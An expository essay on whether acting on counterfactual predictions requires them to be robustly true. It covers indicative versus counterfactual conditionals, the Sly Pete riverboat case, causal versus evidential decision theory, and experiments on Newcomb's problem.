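# Whether acting on counterfactual predictions requires that they be robustly true

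## What is a counterfactual prediction, and what would make one robust?

A counterfactual prediction is a prediction of what would happen if an agent took a given action, whether or not the agent ends up taking it. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program that plans. To choose between actions, an agent needs at least one such prediction for each. It then takes only one action, so its predictions about the others concern things it never does. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how good these predictions have to be before it is rational to act on them. One natural view is that they must be robustly true, meaning that they are true and would still be true across some range of alternatives, but "robustly" could refer to several quite different ranges.

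Someone about to go for a long walk is deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She predicts that if she takes it, she will stay dry but have to carry it. She also predicts that if she leaves it at home, she will get wet if it rains, and stay dry with nothing to carry if it doesn't. If she takes it, she will find out on the walk whether the first prediction was right, but she can check the second only indirectly, by looking at the weather and working out what would have happened without the umbrella.

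Mellor and Bradley (2022), in *Conditionals*, describe a traveller who is deciding whether to pay extra to fly first class. He would most like to fly first class without paying, and he gives up that hope only because he believes that if he does not pay, he will not fly first class. If he then pays, he does so partly because of a belief about what would have happened if he had not.

### Indicative and counterfactual conditionals

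Predictions like these are conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C". A is the antecedent, or if-clause, and C is the consequent. Philosophers usually explain the two main kinds of conditional with a pair of sentences about the murder of President Kennedy, which they owe to the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

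Everyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." As far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone, and if so, the sentence "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is false. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, which people judge by supposing that the if-clause is actually true. The second is a counterfactual conditional, which people judge by supposing that the if-clause had been made true while holding other facts fixed.

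It is less clear how to classify conditionals with "will", the kind people mostly use when they deliberate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a speaker warns a sceptical friend that he will get hurt if he goes into a building. The friend stays outside, the roof falls in, and the speaker says that if he had gone in he would have got hurt. The warning seems to have become a counterfactual with the same content. Some theorists therefore class "will" conditionals with the counterfactuals, while others class them with the indicatives. A counterfactual prediction can take either form, "will" or "would".

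### The Ramsey test

Most later work on how people decide whether to accept an indicative conditional starts from a remark that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made in 1929. In what is now called the Ramsey test, a person adds the if-clause hypothetically to what they already believe, then sees what they think of the consequent. Accepting "if A, then C" in this sense means only believing C on the supposition of A, which a person can do without using the conditional to make a choice.

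Acceptance comes in degrees. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that A is false, 40% likely that A and C are both true, and 10% likely that A is true without C. When she supposes A, she sets aside the possibilities in which A is false. In those that remain, C is four times as likely as not, so she accepts "if A, C" with 80% confidence. This is the conditional probability of C given A, which is the probability of A and C together divided by the probability of A.

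Logic textbooks give a simpler rule, on which "if A, C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. The rule is awkward for predictions about options, because it makes every prediction about an untaken option true. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who is 90% certain that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that she will decline if an offer comes. By the Ramsey test, their confidence in "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline" should be 10%. By the textbook rule it should be 91%, the sum of the 90% chance that there is no offer and the 1% chance that there is one and Sue declines it. H. P. Grice, the rule's best-known defender, argued that many conditionals that sound wrong are true but misleading to assert.

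### Closest worlds

The most widely held account of counterfactuals among philosophers comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They ranked possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, by how similar they are to the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest (most similar) worlds in which A holds. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room, because in the closest worlds where the speaker strikes it, the match is still dry and the room still has oxygen.

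Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which worlds count as close to ours. Lewis at first relied on our everyday sense of overall similarity, and the philosopher Kit Fine produced a counterexample. In it, President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch seems far more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war does.

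Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a possible world similar to ours. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most. Keeping as much of space and time as possible exactly as it actually is comes second, and avoiding even small violations of law comes third. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit is therefore no advantage, because it requires an extra small miracle and makes the future only roughly like the actual one.

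The ranking has counterexamples too, including one about a choice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). You decline to bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend says that if you had bet, you would have won. Most people agree with the friend. They hold fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after you declined. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

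### Backtracking

Two people stand on top of a high building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, he would die. The other disagrees, saying that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net and he would live.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* retells this example from Frank Jackson (1977) to show how much depends on what a speaker holds fixed. The person who predicts death holds fixed the absence of a net, while the person who predicts survival holds fixed his own wish to live and lets the net vary. The second person is backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed action back to what must have led to it, and then forward to its outcome.

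Gallow thinks both speakers may be saying something true, because they hold different things fixed and so make different claims. Jackson thinks the second speaker has confused an indicative conditional with a counterfactual, and that as a counterfactual his claim is false. The confusion is understandable, since anyone who learned that a contented friend had in fact jumped might well conclude that there must have been a net. Lewis's ranking permits some backtracking, but only into the very recent past. Gallow himself is interested in what he calls causal counterfactuals, which hold fixed whatever the supposed action does not causally influence.

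### Expected utility

An agent who is unsure of her predictions needs some way to weigh them, and the standard one is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this out for the umbrella:

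| Option | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry, encumbered: 5 | Dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | Wet: 0 | Dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. With these utilities she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one half, so her choice should be the same whether the forecast is 55% or 95%. The choice also depends on the utilities. Suppose she assigns 2 to getting wet, 4 to carrying the umbrella and 8 to walking dry without it. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but with rain still at 60%, leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

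The umbrella is an easy case because carrying it has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a harder one, in which a student is wondering whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. But she ignores the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. She needs to know how likely she is to pass if she studies and how likely if she does not.

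That "if" can be read in two ways, which give two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theorists rank options by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that she takes them, while causal decision theorists rank options by the outcomes she can expect them to cause. Both theories favour studying in the student's case. They differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose an inherited condition gives people both an illness and a liking for some harmless habit. Taking up the habit is then evidence that one has the illness, and evidential decision theorists count that against it. Causal decision theorists do not, because abstaining would not change whether a person has the condition.

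Brian Hedden has suggested renaming the causal view "counterfactual decision theory", because its guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them. Gallow thinks the change is unnecessary.

### What "robustly true" could mean

Calling a counterfactual prediction robust could mean at least six things, and a prediction can be robust in some of these senses but not others.

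- It is certain, and not merely probable. The walker can be sure that if she takes the umbrella she will have to carry it, but it is only 60% likely that if she leaves it she will get wet. By a strict enough standard almost nothing qualifies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that even "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that all the air would end up outside.

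- It is still probable once one supposes that the agent takes the action, a condition that Jackson calls robustness with respect to the antecedent. Lewis imagined someone who says of some wholesome mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live", knowing that the listener will now leave them alone. What he says is true, because the listener does not eat them. Suppose that she does eat them, though, and there is no longer any reason to believe it.

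- It is true in other circumstances, and for other ways of doing the same thing. Mellor and Bradley call the inference from "I take a walk" to "I get wet" safe when the weather is foul and unsafe when it is fine, and they reserve the word "valid" for inferences that are safe in all circumstances. As for ways of acting, a match that would light if you struck it would not light if you dipped it in water and then struck it.

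- The agent's own decision does not change how probable it is. A driver expects that if he takes the back road he will find it empty. Then he notices that he has more or less decided to take it, reflects that other drivers think much as he does, and becomes less sure.

- It holds on the assumption of any of the options, including those the agent rejects. Suppose the walker always looks at the sky before she decides, and consider the prediction that if she took the umbrella she would carry it for nothing. Assume that she leaves it behind, and the sky was probably clear, so the prediction is probably right. Assume that she takes it, and there were probably clouds, so the prediction is probably wrong.

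- It is still accurate after a search has picked it out as the best-looking of many. A house-hunter estimates the journey to work from each of fifty addresses, with errors in both directions, and chooses the address with the shortest estimate. The estimates may be right on average, but the one she has chosen is more likely than the rest to be too short.

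## Why are some conditionals right to believe but wrong to act on?

In a case the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented in 1981, Sly Pete and Mr Stone are playing poker on a Mississippi riverboat, and Pete must either call or fold. If he calls, both men show their hands and the better hand wins. Gibbard is in the room too, with two henchmen. Zack sees that Stone's hand is quite good and secretly signals its contents to Pete. Jack sees both hands and knows that Pete's is weaker. Then everyone except the two players has to leave.

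Zack believes that if Pete calls, he will win, because Pete knows Stone's cards and would not call with a losing hand. Jack believes that if Pete calls, he will lose, because Jack has seen that Pete's hand is worse than Stone's. Both are right to believe what they do, and neither is mistaken about any relevant fact. But if Pete overhears them both while he is still undecided, Jack's conditional gives him a good reason to fold, whereas he will lose if he acts on Zack's by calling.

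Schwarz's *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals* quotes the original passage in full. In it, the two men slip Gibbard notes a few minutes later, one reading "If Pete called, he won" and the other "If Pete called, he lost". Gibbard does not know who wrote which, but he trusts both men, so he concludes that Pete folded. He was arguing against theories on which indicative conditionals are true or false. Two conditionals with the same if-clause and contradictory consequents should not both be true, yet it is hard to say which of these is false. Later philosophers had the notes arrive before Pete's decision, so that they could serve as advice.

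Zack's advice is bad for a reason other than the strength of his evidence, which may look weaker than Jack's. Krzyżanowska (2018), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, describes a version in which Jack sees only that Stone has a very high hand, such as four of a kind, and works out that Pete has less than a 5% chance of beating it. Jack is now unsure too, but Pete should still listen to him rather than to Zack.

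### Jackson's robustness

Perhaps Zack's conditional is not robust enough. Frank Jackson's theory of indicative conditionals gives this idea a precise form, and Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, adopted it in place of his own earlier theory. Jackson accepts the logic textbooks' rule for "if", and philosophers call a conditional that follows it a material conditional. Jackson adds that a speaker who says "if" also signals that she would go on believing the material conditional if she learned that A is true. She can properly assert "if A, C" when two probabilities are both high:

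- the probability of the material conditional
- the probability of the material conditional given A.

The probability of the material conditional "if A, then C" given A is the same as the probability of C given A, because once A is true, the conditional is true exactly when C is. If this probability is high, the unconditional probability of the material conditional must be high as well.

Suppose Zack thinks Pete is 50% likely to call and, allowing for a misread signal, 98% likely to win if he does. Zack then gives a probability of 0.49 to Pete calling and winning, 0.01 to him calling and losing, and 0.50 to him folding. The material conditional "if Pete calls, he will win" is false only if Pete calls and loses, so its probability is 0.99. Given that Pete calls, its probability is 0.49/0.50, or 0.98. Zack's conditional easily meets Jackson's condition but is still terrible advice, so robustness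 with respect to the antecedent is not enough to make a conditional fit to act on.

Jackson had a different purpose in mind. Speakers want what they say to stay useful to listeners whose beliefs partly differ from theirs, including listeners who know something they don't. In one of Lewis's examples, a speaker says that Fred will not study, and that if he does he still won't pass. A listener who thinks that Fred will study can reject the first claim and still rely on the second. In the same way, someone who knows only what Zack knows, and then hears that Pete called, should expect that Pete won. Pete's position is different because he is deciding whether to call, rather than learning whether he did.

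Lewis noticed a relevant gap in the condition. A belief can be probable given A and yet not survive the discovery of A, because the discovery may bring other information with it. In his example, a speaker says that he will never believe it if Reagan works for the KGB, because a KGB able to install a president could also control the news. It is highly probable that he will never believe it, given that Reagan works for the KGB. But if he learned that Reagan did, he would believe it. Similarly, if Zack learns that Pete called because he overheard Zack's prediction, Zack should no longer expect Pete to win.

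Jackson also raised a puzzle about the riverboat, which Schwarz explains with two fair coins and the conditional "if the first coin landed heads, the two coins landed the same way". Learning that the coins landed the same way seems to make the conditional almost certainly true, while learning that the second coin landed tails seems to make it almost certainly false. But both coins are tails in half the cases where they match, and in half the cases where the second coin is tails. If each piece of evidence had the effect it seems to have, the conditional would have to be both probably true and probably false when both coins land tails. Schwarz concludes that people cannot trust their intuitions about how strongly evidence supports a conditional. This gives Pete a further reason not to choose between the notes by how well supported each one sounds.

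### Asking what would happen

Gibbard and William Harper had already proposed a remedy in 1978. They thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act, and therefore needs counterfactual conditionals. To judge "if Pete were to call, he would win", we imagine a small change that leads Pete to call but leaves the cards as they are. Pete would then lose, so the counterfactual is false.

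Zack doesn't know Pete's cards, but this way of judging would change his advice too. If Pete always calls when he has the better hand, then on the numbers above Zack thinks it 49% likely that Pete has the better hand. He should therefore be 49% confident that Pete would win if some whim made him call. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, uses a simpler card game in which Pete keeps $1,000 if he quits, doubles it if he plays and wins, and loses it all if he plays and loses. With those stakes, calling is worth $1,960 on average if Pete has a 98% chance of winning, but $980 if he has a 49% chance. So Zack should narrowly prefer that Pete fold, even though he thinks it almost certain that Pete will win if he calls.

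Gibbard and Harper's proposal gives the right answer in the riverboat case, but insisting on the word "would" is not enough. People constantly deliberate using conditionals with "will", and usually nothing goes wrong. In Krzyżanowska's examples, a cook thinks the sauce will be tastier if she adds fresh herbs, and friends think they won't be late for a concert if they take a cab.

"Would" doesn't always keep the right facts fixed either. In a story of Lewis's, two friends quarrelled yesterday and one of them is still furious. The other is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he were to ask today, there would have been no quarrel, and his friend would help him. This reasoning uses "would" throughout, but it doesn't help him decide whether to ask. In *Subjunctive Biscuit and Stand-Off Conditionals*, Swanson also constructs versions of the Sly Pete case with subjunctive conditionals.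 In these, speakers with no relevant false beliefs can properly assert contradictory consequents of the same if-clause. To rule such cases out, Gibbard and Harper have to specify that Pete should hold the cards fixed. A "will" conditional would serve him equally well if he judged it that way.

### Reasoning back from the act

Keith DeRose (2010) thinks that the conditionals people deliberate with are indicatives, and that they are safe to use unless the reasons for accepting them involve backtracking. Zack backtracks when he supposes that Pete calls, infers that Pete must have the better hand, and then reasons forward to Pete's win. Jack reasons directly from the call and the cards to Pete's loss.

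DeRose's other main example is Sophie, who is choosing between going to a seminary and joining the army. She knows that choosing the seminary is very strong evidence, even for people who have heard about the connection, of having a genetic condition that almost always kills people before they are 40. She can therefore accept that if she goes to the seminary, she will very probably die before 40. But this gives her no reason to join the army, because her choice does not affect whether she has the condition.

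Suppose Sophie thinks it 10% likely that she will choose the seminary. She thinks she has a 90% chance of having the condition if she chooses the seminary and a 10% chance if she doesn't, which makes her overall chance 18%. For simplicity, assume that everyone with the condition dies young and everyone without it lives past 40. An evidential decision theorist compares a 90% chance of early death if she chooses the seminary with a 10% chance if she doesn't, and counts the difference heavily against the seminary. A causal decision theorist uses an 18% chance of early death for both careers, so the condition makes no difference to her choice.

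If the causal decision theorist is right, Jackson's condition is not necessary for good advice either. Sophie can act on the prediction that she would probably live past 40 if she were to go to the seminary, because she thinks this 82% likely, even though her chance of living past 40 given that she goes is only 10%.

DeRose infers that "if I were to" conditionals about the future belong with the indicatives. Part of his evidence is that a speaker seems to contradict himself when he says that Eve will sin if he puts her in a certain situation, but that she wouldn't sin if he were to put her there. The two sentences about Oswald, by contrast, do not contradict each other. DeRose then has to explain what "were" adds. In his view it draws attention to the possibility that the if-clause is false, and a speaker should not use it if her reasons involve backtracking. This makes the "were" form especially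 suitable for giving advice.

Barnett criticized this account in 2012, and DeRose (2012) replied in the same journal. Barnett objected to how DeRose classifies conditionals about the future. He also objected that DeRose made "were" conditionals implausibly hard to understand by using the concept of deliberation to explain their meaning. One of DeRose's examples is "If the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby", and it would be odd if people needed a concept of deliberation to understand it. DeRose rejects both criticisms. He adds that his theory is best read as saying that the "were" and "will" forms differ in literal content, in ways that matter to deliberation. The dispute is mostly about what English sentences mean, and even if Barnett is right about that, backtracking could still explain why Zack's advice is bad.

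A more direct objection to the diagnosis is that Zack need not reason backwards, as Dohrn points out in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*. Zack can start from what he knows of Pete's method, which is to find out his opponent's cards and call only with the better hand. That method and the rules of poker imply that if Pete calls, he wins. DeRose might answer that the method makes the call depend on the cards, so the premise still contains the backward step. But then the fault lies in what Zack's evidence is about, not in the order in which he reasons.

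Dohrn also argues that backtracking is sometimes proper in deliberation. In one example, a man thinks he should go to an exhibition only if he appreciates the artworks for their own sake. He realises he would be going out of snobbery, so he decides not to go. He has reasoned from the act back to its motive, and this seems a legitimate part of his decision. Dohrn makes the same point with Andy Egan's case of a man who would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but believes that only a psychopath would press it.

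### Explaining the act

Krzyżanowska argues that backtracking is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a conditional bad advice. To show that it is not sufficient, she gives the example "If Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law". A speaker reaches this conditional by imagining Malcolm in such a job and working back to the studies that would lead to it, yet the advice is useful to him. A referee objected that the speaker could reach it from general knowledge of means and ends. Krzyżanowska replied that some speakers do reason backwards, and that this is enough for her argument. But such a speaker reasons from a goal back to the means, whereas Zack reasons from an act back to its causes, so DeRose could accept the advice to Malcolm without giving up his view of Zack.

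Two of her other examples are conditionals that do not seem to report a cause. One is "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog." This is good advice for a family looking for a pet because retrievers are generally friendly, even though buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. The example is a problem for anyone who thinks that the if-clause must cause the consequent, but less of a problem for Gibbard and Harper, since the family's choice does cause them to own a friendly dog.

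In the other example, Felix has found a strange purple suede jacket in a thrift shop, and his friend Felicity doubts that he is confident enough to wear it. Two days later, she mistakes someone in the distance for Felix in the jacket and says, "If Felix wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything." Felix is in fact still making up his mind and is building up his confidence in small steps, so he should not take her remark as advice. Krzyżanowska says that no backtracking is involved, because being comfortable in extravagant clothes is not a cause of being able to wear the jacket. This is debatable, since Felicity treats the jacket as a sign of confidence Felix already has, and that confidence looks very much like a cause of his wearing it.

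On her own account, a conditional expresses an inference from the if-clause and background knowledge to the consequent. In useless conditionals, this inference includes an abductive step, an inference to the best explanation. The best explanation of Pete's calling is that he has the winning hand. Similarly, a friend who sees Charlie in a Maserati showroom says that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel, because the best explanation of the purchase would be that Charlie is rich. But Charlie is not rich, and buying the car would not make him so. By contrast, "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" involves no explanation of why he buys it, and is useful for him to know. Someone deciding whether to do something wants to know what it would lead to, not what would explain his doing it.

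This covers the Maserati, the riverboat and the jacket, and it explains why people seldom mistake such remarks for advice. But one of Krzyżanowska's own examples suggests that an abductive step can be harmless. Judy gets very stressed before talks, and a friend infers from her stress that she is giving one soon. The friend then concludes that if Judy is so stressed, she will speak too quickly for anyone to follow. Krzyżanowska counts this conditional as potentially useful because it might lead Judy to work on relaxing, even though the friend reached it partly through the abductive inference about the talk. In Dohrn's exhibition case, the explanation of the act is itself the relevant consideration. Krzyżanowska says that useless conditionals "significantly depend" on explanatory reasoning, but leaves open what that dependence consists in.

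### Predictions that fail when someone relies on them

Dohrn proposes that a conditional is useless in a deliberation if it is acceptable only when the deliberation does not depend on it. Zack's prediction is acceptable because Pete decides by looking at the cards. If Pete instead reasoned "If I call, I will win, so I should call", he would no longer be using the method that made the prediction reliable. Jack's prediction doesn't have this weakness, because Pete will lose if he calls, whatever his reason for calling.

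The Maserati example fits as well. Charlie's purchase would be evidence of wealth only if he bought the car for the usual reasons, and his friend's remark is not one of them. Unlike Jackson's condition, Dohrn's test also depends on how the agent would use the conditional.

Dohrn's test has more trouble with Sophie. DeRose stipulates that her choice of the seminary would be strong evidence of the condition even though she has heard about the connection. If her choice would still be strong evidence when she reasons from the conditional itself, then relying on the conditional does not undermine it, and Dohrn's test gives her no reason to set it aside. An evidential decision theorist would welcome that result, but a causal decision theorist would say that Dohrn has found one way a conditional can be bad advice and missed the one that applies to Sophie.

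Bonanno focuses on the agent's beliefs rather than the kind of conditional. His example is a game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3, in which the higher card wins. Pete holds the 1 and his opponent Gus holds the 2. Zack sees only Gus's card and is sure that Pete won't play if he knows he has the lower card. He therefore thinks Pete either has the 3 and will play or has the 1 and will quit. Jack sees both cards. Under the textbook rule, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If Pete quits, as he should, Zack's "if Pete plays, he will win" and Jack's "if Pete plays, he will lose" are therefore both true, so truth in this sense can't be used to distinguish good advice from bad.

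Bonanno sets two conditions on a deliberator's beliefs. She must think she might take each of her options, and her beliefs about her circumstances must be the same whichever option she supposes she takes. Zack's beliefs fail the second condition because he thinks Pete has the 3 if Pete plays and the 1 if Pete quits. Pete's own beliefs meet it, since he knows that he has the 1 and that Gus has the 2 or the 3, and neither belief depends on what he does.

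Bonanno shows that when an agent's beliefs meet both conditions, even the material conditional is good enough for choosing between options. A material conditional is true whenever the agent does not take the option, which is the usual worry about relying on it. But since she thinks she might take the option, she cannot believe the conditional for that reason alone. She has to believe that the outcome follows in every case she considers possible in which she takes the option.

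The second condition still allows outcomes to depend on what the agent does. In one of Bonanno's examples, someone thinks there is a 70% chance that he has a gene that makes smoking cause cancer. Supposing that he smokes doesn't change his belief about the gene, but he expects a 70% chance of cancer if he smokes and none if he doesn't.

Bonanno's conditions rule out Sophie's conditional because her belief about the genetic condition changes with the career she supposes she chooses. The conditions also give the right results for the jacket and the retriever. Felix's confidence is part of his circumstances, so under them he can't raise his estimate of it by supposing he wears the jacket. Retrievers' friendliness is likewise part of the family's circumstances, and the family believes retrievers are friendly whichever dog they suppose they buy.

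However, an evidential decision theorist will say that the second condition assumes what it ought to prove, since the two theories disagree about whether an agent may treat her own choice as evidence about her circumstances. Bonanno's model also supplements the material conditional with a separate function that specifies which outcome each action causes in each set of circumstances, so most of the causal information is already there before the agent considers any conditionals.

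### Do people treat their choices as evidence?

Krzyżanowska thinks decision theorists have overlooked something that ordinary speakers rarely miss. Psychologists have tested the related idea that people think of their own choices as interventions. An intervention sets something from outside and cuts its connection with its usual causes. If Pete thinks of his call as an intervention, he won't take it as a sign that he holds good cards.

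Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, report four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of the situation, not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. In earlier work by the same researchers, participants learned that an action and a good outcome went together, either because the action caused the outcome or because something unseen caused both. They wanted to take the action in the first case and were comparatively indifferent in the second.

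Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested the theory on cases where two effects have a common cause. They asked people how likely one effect was when the other had been produced by someone's deliberate choice, produced by an intervention, or merely observed. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts. But they also did not reflect how common the shared cause was, which looks like a mistake. Even if Sophie's choice is no evidence about whether she has the genetic condition, her chance of dying young still depends on how common the condition is.

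In *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, Nichols and Danks (2007) had 48 students learn the effects of two fertilizers by looking at a series of plants, some of which had received one or both. Each student then chose one fertilizer and received a dollar if the plant bloomed. When one fertilizer made plants bloom 75% of the time and the other did nothing, 45 of the 48 chose the one that worked. When both worked but one was much stronger, 39 chose the stronger one.

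The students were worse at judging how strong the causes were. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the useless fertilizer an average of −23, as if it prevented blooming. Most of them chose well anyway, because they ranked the two fertilizers correctly. But the fertilizer that caused more blooming was also the better sign of blooming, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students thought of their choices as interventions or as evidence.

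*Repeated Causal Decision Making* (Hagmayer and Meder, 2013) reports experiments in which people made the same kind of decision repeatedly. Participants' behaviour depended strongly on their causal beliefs, which they used to work out what would follow when the situation changed.

People are less consistent when their choice is an almost perfect sign of something it does not cause. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments based on Newcomb's problem. Participants imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already predicted whether they will take it. If it predicted that they would refuse, the show has put $1 million in their bank account. A causal decision theorist takes the $1,000, since doing so cannot change whether the million is in the account. An evidential decision theorist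 refuses, because refusing is excellent evidence that the million is there.

In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, but in the second only 31 of 92 did. The researchers had made three changes: they said the machine used information collected before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked comprehension questions about cases where the machine was wrong as well as right. They think the new questions probably mattered most, because these drew attention to the fact that the money is already there or not. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the experiments cannot show which mattered most. They also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks, so the results may not hold for people in general.

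In earlier studies, too, most people gave the evidential answer. It was the choice of 74% of the 652 readers who wrote in after *Scientific American* discussed the problem in 1974, and of 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky used a computer program as the predictor, to make it clearer that choices could not affect earlier predictions, and 65% of 40 people still gave the evidential answer. Some of them may have believed that their choice affected the prediction. Any who did were treating the choice as a cause, so they cannot be counted as evidential decision theorists.

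The game-show researchers also asked people to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The causal decision theorist James Joyce says that someone who rightly takes the $1,000 can still hope to learn that she refused it, since that news would mean she is almost certainly rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. Most of them do not seem to have drawn Joyce's distinction between a good choice and good news, though some may just have wanted their answers to match.

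## Must the prediction be true, or is a probability enough?

By the time Pete has to call or fold, the cards have been dealt. Either he would win if he called or he would lose if he called, and Zack does not know which. Zack can still put a value on calling, because he can estimate how likely Pete would be to win.

Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, built the earliest versions of causal decision theory on this method. They calculate expected utility in the usual way, but weight each outcome by the agent's probability that the option would lead to it:

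U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here A is the option, O is an outcome, V(O) is how much the agent values O, "A □→ O" means "if I were to do A, O would result", and Σ sums over all outcomes. For Pete's call, Zack's probabilities give the earlier figure of 0.49 × $2,000 + 0.51 × $0 = $980. An evidential decision theorist would instead use the probability of O given A and get $1,960.

The agent can use this formula without knowing what would happen. For each option, she considers several rival predictions, at most one of which can be true, and weights each by her probability that it is true. But if she is sure that none of the predictions about an option is true, they all get zero weight, and the formula can give badly wrong results.

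### A bet with no true prediction

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes a bet on a coin flip that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so you would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails. Suppose the flip is a matter of pure chance, and you think there is no fact about how it would turn out if you took the bet. You then give probability 0 to "I would lose $99" and to "I would lose $100". The formula gives the bet a value of 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0. Declining is also worth $0, so the formula permits taking the bet, even though you are certain to lose at least $99 if you do.

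To rule this out, the formula needs an assumption that Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy, which says that for every option and every way the world might be, there is a particular outcome that would result if the agent took the option. Pete's game meets this condition because the cards are already fixed. On Stalnaker's original theory of counterfactuals, every case meets it, because there is always a single closest world in which the agent takes the option. But Stalnaker later allowed that it can be indeterminate which world that is. On this later view, it is true that either you would lose $99 or you would lose $100, but neither half is true by itself, and the formula requires one of them to be.

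A vaguer prediction is enough to make you decline the bad bet. "If I took the bet, I would lose at least $99" is true however the coin would land. But if the prize were $300 instead of $1, you would gain $200 on heads and lose $100 on tails, for an average gain of $50. The prediction that you would either gain $200 or lose $100 is true, but it doesn't help you decide unless you also know how likely heads is.

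### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that there is usually a fact about the chances of each outcome an option might have, though not always a fact about which outcome it would have. By chances he meant objective probabilities, which depend on the coin and how someone flips it, not on what anyone believes. It may not be true that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, but it is true that you would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100.

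He therefore had the agent consider dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a full account of how the things she cares about depend on what she does. In Lewis's version, it lists the chances that the outcomes would have under each of her options. She works out how good an option would be if a given hypothesis K were true, weights the result by her probability for K, and adds up over all the hypotheses:

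U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

If you know that the coin is fair, you have only one hypothesis to consider. On that hypothesis the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, and declining is worth $0, so you should decline. If you think the coin may be biased, you need more than one hypothesis. Suppose you think it equally likely that the chance of heads is 30% and that it is 60%:

| Dependency hypothesis | Your probability | Value of taking the bet | Value of declining |
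|---|---|---|---|
| Heads would have a 30% chance | 0.5 | −$99.70 | $0 |
| Heads would have a 60% chance | 0.5 | −$99.40 | $0 |
| Weighted average | | −$99.55 | $0 |

Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and the earlier one agree if every hypothesis assigns a chance of 1 to one outcome of each option. The earlier formula is therefore a special case of Lewis's, in which nothing relevant is left to chance.

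The weights in Lewis's formula are the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses before she supposes that she takes any particular option. Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* gives an example where this matters. Two coins, A and B, come from the same factory, whose coins either all land heads 90% of the time or all land tails 90% of the time. You think the two possibilities equally likely. You are holding coin A, and coin B is about to be flipped. If you flipped A and it landed heads, you would have evidence that the factory's coins favour heads, and you should become 82% confident that B will land heads too. But if you put A down on the table heads up, you learn nothing about the factory, and you should stay at 50%.

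Now suppose you have already made bets that together lose you $39.65 if both coins show heads, win you $59.35 if A shows heads and B shows tails, and are void if A shows tails. Putting A down heads up has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$39.65) + 0.5 × $59.35 = $9.85. If you used the 82% figure by mistake, you would expect to lose about $22 and refuse. Both 50% and 82% are correct probabilities of B landing heads given that A shows heads, but only the 50% applies to the action you are considering.

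### Hedden and Gallow

Brian Hedden, who would like to rename causal decision theory, accepts the original Stalnaker and Gibbard–Harper formula and argues that it is better than a properly causal theory. In one of his examples, you want a window broken and somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you threw a rock too, yours would knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would waste energy, because the window would break anyway. Hedden concludes that an agent should care about what would happen if she acted, not what her action would cause.

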